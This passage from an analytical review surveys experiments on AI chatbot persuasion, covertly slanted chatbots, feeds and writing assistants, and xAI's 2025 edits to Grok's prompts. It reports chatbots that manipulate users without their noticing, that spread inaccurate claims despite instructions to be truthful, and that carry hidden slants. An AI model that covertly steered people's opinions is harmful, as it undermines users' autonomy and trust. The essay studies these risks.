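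The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. In the method that worked, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model, called a reward model, scored highest. The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. This method added 2.3 pp to the effect of open-weight models but only about 0.6 pp to that of commercial models. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from about 6 pp to 9 pp, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

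A group with a modest budget can build a persuasive chatbot without privileged access to anyone else's, but it would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

The researchers also compared eight prompting strategies. A bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 pp, and telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 pp. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the bare instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which campaigners normally draw out and exchange personal experiences.

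Personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.4 percentage points on average, and never by more than 1 point. The models received a participant's first rating and their explanation of it, and in some versions nine other details such as age and party. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These results make the usual fear of microtargeting look exaggerated, but they don't cover a chatbot that remembers a year of someone's conversations.

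Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all the models, 81% of the claims the researchers checked were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. This may be because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive.

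Combining the most effective model, prompt and training would shift views by an estimated 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Effects on voters

Views on political issues are often easier to change than feelings about a presidential candidate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change how people feel about candidates. They asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then randomly assigned each a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the participant's views. Each conversation lasted three rounds, or about six minutes.

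According to Waldron, writing for Cornell University, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports the larger shift among Harris voters, at almost four points, compared with 2.3 for Trump voters. In both accounts the largest shift was about four points, which Waldron describes as roughly four times the effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020.

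The effects were much larger elsewhere. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports double-figure effects in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade people more easily when there is no party label to go by. Most Americans had also had years to form an opinion of Trump, and few are likely to have thought about psychedelics for as long. Measure C would probably be closer to the Massachusetts case.

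These results come from ratings and stated intentions, not actual votes. Science News reports that the American conversations seldom changed how someone planned to vote. A Trump supporter who warms to Harris by four points will usually still vote for Trump, although shifts among the few people who were nearly undecided could matter in a close election.

Facts mattered here too. The chatbots became far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues prevented them from using facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries they made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, even though they had been told to be truthful.

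Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That may have made them more guarded than someone who asks an everyday assistant for help. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that people consider neutral might therefore have more influence than the ones in these experiments.

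### AI against expert persuaders

An effect of 10 pp is hard to interpret without knowing how persuasive a person could be in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes that comparison. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text and, unlike Lin's participants, didn't know whether they were talking to an AI system or a person. The control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

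The researchers worked hard to find good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The top performer in each of these groups could win £1,000.

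| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. (The last row uses the AI's result in that experiment alone, whereas the other rows use its average over the first three experiments, so the leads aren't exactly comparable.)

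None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average, so a few weak persuaders don't explain the AI's lead. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

But an ordinary worker with no preparation had more than a third of the AI's persuasive effect, so part of the effect in these experiments comes from hearing one side of an argument for a quarter of an hour. A popular chatbot can hold that conversation with a very large number of people at once, and no campaign could hire enough debaters to do the same.

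### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages ran to about 54 words and took a minute and a half. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and delayed its replies by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

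This is probably because the limits reduced how much information the AI could provide. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with the limits, compared with about 37 without them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so an increase from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points each, but lowered its score for making them feel understood by only about 7.

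This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits changed length, speed and content together. The number of claims also can't fully explain the results. Coaching raised the debaters' total by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five. Yet they persuaded people as well as the slowed-down AI did with 12, so something else must also have made them persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims would help. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

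If the last explanation is right, the effect has little to do with good reasoning. Participants weren't good at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with whether participants felt their partner had made things up. This is a problem for the theory of epistemic vigilance. People may judge single news headlines well and still be unable to assess 37 claims about housing policy in 14 minutes.

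### Donations, petitions and purchases

Changing a rating costs participants no money, but in the fourth experiment any donation came out of their own £1 bonus. They could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from persuading donors to give more.

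Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested 14,779 people and found that AI persuasion raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. When a chatbot only listed sponsored products first, 26.8% of participants chose one. When it argued for them, the share was 55.5%, even though the products were labelled "Sponsored" and participants knew the chatbot would promote some items.

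All these actions were easy and took place soon after the conversation, so they are weak evidence about a vote several weeks later. Changes in opinion also don't reliably predict what people will do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at prompting political action than at changing opinions. A chatbot that was very good at making people approve of Measure C might not be the best one for getting them to vote.

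### What remains months later

In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained among the American voters. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from their first three experiments with experts, and 2,782 of roughly 4,000 rated the same proposals again. About ten months had passed for most of them, and only five for some.

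By the follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the researchers calculated that 14% of it remained. This estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They hadn't preregistered the follow-up, meaning they hadn't published a plan for it in advance.

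The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser gave no more than the control group.

The effect seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the measured figure was 14%. This suggests that people soon forget or reject most of what a chatbot told them but keep a small part for a long time, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants were only trying to please the researchers, because few would remember after ten months which answer the chatbot had argued for.

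This seriously limits a campaign, because a conversation in January would do little to help it in November. The owner of an everyday chatbot has more opportunities to persuade, because its users come back.

### An example of repetition

Suppose a voter discusses rent control with the same chatbot every ten months. Each time, it argues for a cap and raises her support by 12.9 percentage points. Assume the effects add up and 14% of her accumulated shift survives until the next conversation.

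After the first conversation: 12.9

Just before the second: 12.9 × 0.14 = 1.8

After the second: 1.8 + 12.9 = 14.7

Just before the third: 14.7 × 0.14 = 2.1

After the third: 2.1 + 12.9 = 15.0

After that the figures hardly change. In general the shift just after a conversation approaches

effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share that survives)

which here is 12.9 ÷ 0.86, or 15 pp. Just before each conversation it is about 2 pp. On these assumptions, occasional conversations mostly renew an effect and do not build on it.

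More frequent conversations could shift the voter's support more than a more persuasive chatbot would. If she has one every month and 40% of the shift remains by the next, her support settles 21.5 pp higher just after each conversation and 8.6 pp higher just before the next. If the conversations stayed ten months apart, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the shift remaining just before the next conversation only from about 2 to 4 pp.

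Even that estimate may be too low, because the monthly calculation assumes the shift keeps fading at the same rate, and the follow-up suggests it doesn't. If 14% of each conversation's effect lasts ten months, ten monthly conversations would leave her at least 18 pp above where she started. Both readings of the data are reasonable, but the second gives a shift twice as large.

Neither assumption has direct experimental support. The effects of repeated conversations might not add up, because the second would repeat many of the first one's arguments and the voter would already be closer to full agreement. In the experiments with experts, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among people who began with relatively low support for a proposal and 3.7 points among those who began with relatively high support. The voter might also get tired of hearing about rent. But a year of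 useful answers about other things could make her trust the chatbot more.

The surviving share could also change, because the 14% comes from people who took part in a short study and then went back to their lives. Hearing an argument again before forgetting it might fix it in the voter's memory. Or the voter might hear opposing views from other people, newspapers and rival chatbots in the months between conversations.

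Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, come closer to testing the effect of repeated conversations. They had Italian adults talk to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics, and health misinformation. After each session, participants said how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

The resulting dataset will be useful, but it can't show whether effects accumulate across conversations. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in a participant's arguments and keep to the subject, not to argue for a fixed position. They relied on participants' own impressions of how much they had changed and describe no comparison group that went without the conversations. Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions. Few people are likely to seek out dozens of conversations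 on one subject if most members of a survey panel won't finish four assigned ones.

### Opinions, votes and values

A voter's support for Measure C could rise from 40 to 53 because her beliefs changed or because her preferences did, and the rating doesn't show which. The experiments may have mostly changed beliefs, since factual claims worked best and appeals to people's existing values worked poorly.

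Researchers could test this by asking about choices the chatbot never mentioned, such as whether to replace an old block of flats with a larger one. The voter's answer should shift if she now gives newcomers less weight, but not if she only changed her mind about the economics of rent caps. Without such tests, the findings about issue attitudes are weak evidence for the preference shaping that lock-in would require. A 2-percentage-point difference in support for a policy is also far smaller than the change needed to make a generation want what its government wants.

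The gap between intentions and votes is narrower, because researchers can often obtain official records of who voted. Those records don't show whom people voted for, so researchers would still need to ask voters about their choices.

### Who takes part

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who signed up for online studies and were paid to finish them. This probably makes the effects look larger than they would be elsewhere, because paid participants read replies that other people might skim, and they hear no opposing arguments during the conversation. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Money therefore wasn't the only thing that kept them talking, though they had already agreed to take part in a study.

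People who would never agree to such a conversation may also respond differently. In the experiments with experts, AI's lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups defined by demographics, politics and psychology, so one unusual kind of participant is less likely to have produced the result. But this isn't evidence about people who don't join online panels.

Other features of the experiments might cause them to understate the effects. The researchers picked the subject, whereas the voter asks about Measure C when she needs to decide on it. She may know little about it and want an answer she can act on. In ordinary use, though, most chatbots don't argue hard for one side, and a reply with 37 claims in favour of a rent cap would make many people suspicious. The laboratory figures are best read as estimates of how much a chatbot can change the mind of someone willing to listen when it is set up to persuade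 them.

### Repeated exposure in ordinary use

To find out how a persuasive chatbot affects its regular users, researchers would have to follow them for months while they used it for their own purposes. Broockman and Kalla's experiment with Fox News viewers is a good model because it changed only one part of people's normal media diet.

In a chatbot version, researchers might recruit people who already use an assistant most days and give them one built on a commercial model. They would randomly assign each person an ordinary version, a version that argued for rent control whenever housing came up, or a version that argued against it. Using both directions would keep the study from tilting local opinion. Participants would choose what to ask. Over six months, the researchers would record how often housing came up and measure opinions, trade-offs between values, and turnout. They would then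 remove the slant and measure everything again six months later.

The study would need about 3,500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points, if ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, or about 5,300 if a third of them drop out. Comparing people who had raised housing once with those who had raised it ten times would give a first indication of whether effects accumulate. People who ask about housing often may differ from those who don't, so a stricter test would also randomise how often the assistant brought it up.

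Participants would have to consent beforehand to using an assistant that might be slanted on some subjects. That warning would probably make them harder to persuade than ordinary users, so a small effect would be difficult to interpret. But a large effect that lasted after the slant was removed would be strong evidence that repetition matters.

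## Whether people are influenced without noticing

A company could steer its users much less obviously than the chatbots in most persuasion experiments, which argue for one side for several minutes. It could change the order of posts in a feed or which facts come first in a summary, and few users would think of either as persuasion. Researchers have found that slanted feeds, summaries and writing assistants can shift opinions, and that many people who use slanted writing assistants don't notice the slant.

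### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X took no part in the experiment, which 4,965 people completed.

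About three quarters of these people had already been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers switched it on for some of those who hadn't been using it and off for some of those who had.

| Opinion after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
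| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Average share of their policy priorities that Republicans also stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |

Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations on the researchers' combined measures. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. This estimate comes from only 1,206 people, the ones who began on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

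Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. About 17% of posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 15% in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (27% compared with 22%) and fewer from news organisations (11% compared with 27%).

Participants knew which feed they had, but none of the study's main outcomes measured whether they noticed a political tilt. Two or three extra conservative posts in a hundred would be hard to spot without counting. The loss of more than half the news posts would be easier to notice, though a user might just think the feed had become more entertaining.

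### Why switching it off changed nothing

People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why the effect persists. Suppose the feed shows the voter a furious post about Measure C by a landlords' activist, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows. The researchers checked what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. For those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for those who had never switched.

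This probably isn't the whole explanation. Only 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed any conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Some people may have kept an opinion once they had formed it. No participant had the algorithm turned on and then off, so the experiment doesn't directly show that anyone's new opinions lasted after it was turned off.

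Even so, the result helps explain an earlier one. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. The experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either, so many people may have been wrong to take it as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. If an algorithm has already influenced whom people follow and what they think, removing it for a few months may not undo that influence.

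Both findings can therefore be right, but the X experiment doesn't prove that Meta's algorithm had an earlier effect on Facebook and Instagram users, and there may have been none to reverse. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed may also be unusual. They were somewhat older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but they may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see.

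The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended the tilt. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so the tilt could be a by-product of maximising engagement. Other researchers had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, and Musk didn't publicly endorse Trump until about a year after the experiment. The tilt could still have been deliberate, but to establish that, investigators would need internal documents or testimony about why engineers chose those ranking rules.

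### Accurate summaries with a slant

A chatbot's latent bias can also influence people who only want facts. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Each person read one of four versions: Wikipedia's, GPT-4o's default summaries, or GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. The AI summaries were factually accurate.

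Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. GPT-4o moved readers about half as far when it wasn't instructed to take a side as when it was instructed to be liberal. The difference between Wikipedia and the default summaries was small, as if one reader in ten had moved one step along the scale.

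Each version had fewer than 500 readers on average, and the default summaries' effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined liberal, moderate and conservative readers. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either, so the experiment shows that two popular sources lead people to slightly different opinions, but not which source is closer to a fair account. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the net effect of chatbots depends on how good their information is compared with the alternatives, and describes an experiment in which using a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as using Google Search.

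### Writing assistants that finish the sentence

A writing assistant may influence people more directly, because it suggests what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

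In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions in the other direction, and both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they hadn't just accepted whatever the assistant offered.

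Only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it supported their opinion. When it contradicted them, 30% noticed, but more than half still called it balanced and reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues estimated who agreed with the assistant by asking participants after the task what they had thought before it, so the assistant may have affected those answers too.

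Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since run two similar experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that suggestions favouring standardised tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant.

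The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before the second experiment, so they didn't have to rely on participants' memories. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and again moved towards the assistant's position. The researchers warned some participants that the assistant was biased and told others straight after they had written, but neither group moved any less.

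### Chatbots with a hidden side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 without telling them that it might have hidden liberal or conservative instructions. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7% and raised spending on veterans by 5.5%. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised education by 5.0% and cut public safety by 6.6%.

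The liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots used similar rhetorical techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but the conservative one stressed safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed equality and residents who needed support. In another task, on obscure political topics, about four in five participants began by asking what the topic was. Voters might likewise begin by asking what Measure C is, and they would have little reason to expect an argument in reply.

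Of the people with a slanted chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. This may not mean that they detected the slant, even though the figure looks more encouraging than the results for writing assistants, because people who guessed at random would be right about half the time. To know how many detected it, we would also need to know how many people with the neutral chatbot called it biased. The people who recognised the bias seemed to be swayed about as much as those who didn't, though Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

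*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when the promotion was subtler. Participants mostly kept their choices even after the researchers told them what the chatbot had been doing.

People seem more likely to resist a slant that conflicts with their values. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but framed them differently. On average, people moved in the direction the framing favoured. But a third of conservatives hardened their position when the framing favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals did so when it favoured increases. The study was exploratory, covered one issue,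 and excluded another 178 people who didn't finish. Its results fit Jakesch's finding that people notice a slant more often when they disagree with it, which suggests that a company could more easily push people further in a direction they already lean than convert them unnoticed.

### Why good reasoning may not help

A voter can reason perfectly well from the evidence in front of her and still reach the wrong conclusion if somebody else chose the evidence. Suppose there are ten equally good studies of rent caps, five suggesting that Measure C would raise rents in the long run and five suggesting that it wouldn't. Each study should double the odds in favour of whichever conclusion it supports. If the voter starts out undecided and reads all ten, the studies cancel out:

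2⁵ ÷ 2⁵ = 1, or a 50% chance that rents would rise

Now suppose the chatbot shows her four studies that predict higher rents and one that doesn't. If she thinks they are a fair sample, her odds become

2⁴ ÷ 2 = 8, or an 89% chance

She has handled each of the five studies correctly, and reading them more carefully wouldn't help, because she doesn't know how the chatbot chose them. If she knew that it would have shown four against and one in favour whatever the full set of studies looked like, she would learn nothing from the proportion and stay at 50%. The numbers are invented, but a controller can mislead people in this way without overcoming their judgement.

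They may also explain why noticing a bias helps so little. A voter who suspects that the chatbot is biased against Measure C doesn't know whether it left out one study or fifty. She could cut her confidence from 89% to 75% and still be far too confident.

Warnings have worked better in some other experiments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who held a misconception about economics changed their minds 28% less if they first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. They wrote more and argued back, but the chatbot still had most of its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect, in an experiment where one group saw its exact instructions before the conversation. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026)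 found that people making medical judgements followed fewer incorrect suggestions when a message stressed how often the AI was wrong.

In all of these experiments, people could dispute a claim or check a recommendation. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the user's own sentence and may be harder to treat as someone else's argument. This could be why the warnings failed for writing assistants, though nobody has tested this directly.

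### Selecting evidence or bypassing reasoning

Bracker and van Woudenberg hold that epistemic autonomy includes forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive abilities. Influence can go unnoticed without bypassing those abilities. The readers of GPT-4o's history summaries understood what they read and drew conclusions that they might have defended well. But they didn't know how a different account would have described the same strike. The feed on X probably worked similarly, by changing which posts people saw and thought about, although repetition and the posts' tone may also have played a part.

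The writing assistants are the best candidates for influence that bypasses reasoning. Jakesch and colleagues think that their assistant worked partly below awareness. If people had been weighing its arguments, their posts should have moved towards its view gradually, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, which also suggests that the assistant did not work only by giving people arguments to weigh.

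Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their own opinion from what they wrote, as they would infer a stranger's from a post. Or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind more easily, and people then reason from those. The first two would bypass the person's judgement of the issue to some extent. The third would be another case of selective evidence, with the selection happening in the person's memory. The comparison with the list doesn't settle the matter either, since people may pay more attention to a suggestion that interrupts them than to a list they can skim.

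On the whole, there is much stronger evidence that slanted systems influence people by selecting the evidence they see than by bypassing their reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means that people's ability to reason is intact and that a better range of sources could correct the result. It is less reassuring about their dependence on whoever controls the infrastructure. Training people to think more carefully might protect them if slanted systems worked mainly by exploiting mental weaknesses, but a voter who has seen only five of the ten studies needs somebody to show her the other five.

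The distinction also affects what counts as a violation of autonomy. Bypassing someone's reasoning is objectionable even if it leads her to a true belief. Selecting evidence for her, as a good librarian does, is unavoidable because nobody can read everything. It undermines her autonomy when she misplaces her trust in the selection, for example by taking a slanted reply for a fair summary. The shoppers who kept their choices after learning about the promotion seem to pass Christman's historical test, since they didn't object once they knew. But some of them may just not have wanted to choose again.

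### How to measure long-run effects

Almost all of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, and even the one on X lasted only seven weeks. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, a press release about the history summaries, suggests that such modest effects could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. Some evidence for this comes from a very different task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged over hundreds of trials whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. But few people have settled opinions about unfamiliar faces, so the result may not apply to opinions they already hold.

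The X results suggest, by contrast, that the effect levels off within weeks. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed held about the same opinions as people who had been using it all along. If its effect kept growing, the long-term users should have been noticeably more conservative. This evidence is weak because people had originally chosen their own feeds, and X had changed a great deal since Musk took over in October 2022.

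A stronger test would start with new users, before an algorithm has influenced whom they follow. The platform would randomly give some of them the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, and researchers would survey both groups after two months, six months, a year and two years. If the gap between the groups' opinions was still widening after a year, that would show that the effect accumulates. After the first year, half of the algorithmic group would switch to the chronological feed to test whether their opinions go back. The six-month chatbot study proposed earlier could also include versions of the chatbot that are equally accurate but frame political subjects differently.

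Such a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and about 6,300 to detect a difference of 0.05, before allowing for dropouts. Researchers should also ask the users of every version whether they think it is slanted, to separate detection from guesswork.

The companies could do this most easily, since they already test changes on random groups of users. Without their help, researchers could compare places that happened to get a product at different times. Cable companies in the United States added Fox News in different towns in different years, which allowed economists to compare towns with and without it. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the channel persuaded 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. AI summaries have also reached different countries and languages at different times. But a clean comparison would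 be harder to find, because people can often use a chatbot before its official launch, and one update can change every user's version on the same day.

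## How precisely owners can steer a system and whether outsiders can tell

A company that can slant its chatbot's answers is less of a threat if its attempts misfire or if outsiders soon expose them. The best public record of such attempts comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, people at xAI changed Grok's political answers several times, sometimes overnight. Some changes had effects they can't have wanted, and users often spotted them quickly. But most of the changes were crude edits to a prompt that outsiders could read, and a slant added in training would be much harder to find.

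### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users of X found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin thought this showed the value of keeping prompts open. He was right, but by his own account one employee had been able to change what Grok told users about Musk and Trump.

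In May 2025, an xAI employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt. Grok began raising the subject in reply to unrelated questions, which made the change very conspicuous. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" and then published the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The July changes followed complaints from Musk. A user had objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that the new prompt also told Grok to assume that subjective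 views from the media are biased. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction on politically incorrect claims. It wrote a different prompt on 11 July, then four days later went back to one that allowed politically incorrect answers.

The radio programme Here & Now (2025) describes a smaller change that went more smoothly. When asked about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok had named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

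### What happened to 41 political answers

The New York Times measured the effect of these edits with 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Times reporters added xAI's old system prompts to Grok through its API and asked the same questions under each, so they could compare the prompts without waiting for the public version to change.

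With the prompt of 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably didn't want the shift to the left.

The reported proportions are consistent with 22 answers moving right and 14 moving left. If each of those 36 answers had been equally likely to move either way, at least 22 would have moved right about one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence of an overall push to the right. Better evidence comes from the wording of the prompts and from a version of Grok sold to businesses without them, which gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. That comparison makes the prompts the most likely source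 of the public version's slant.

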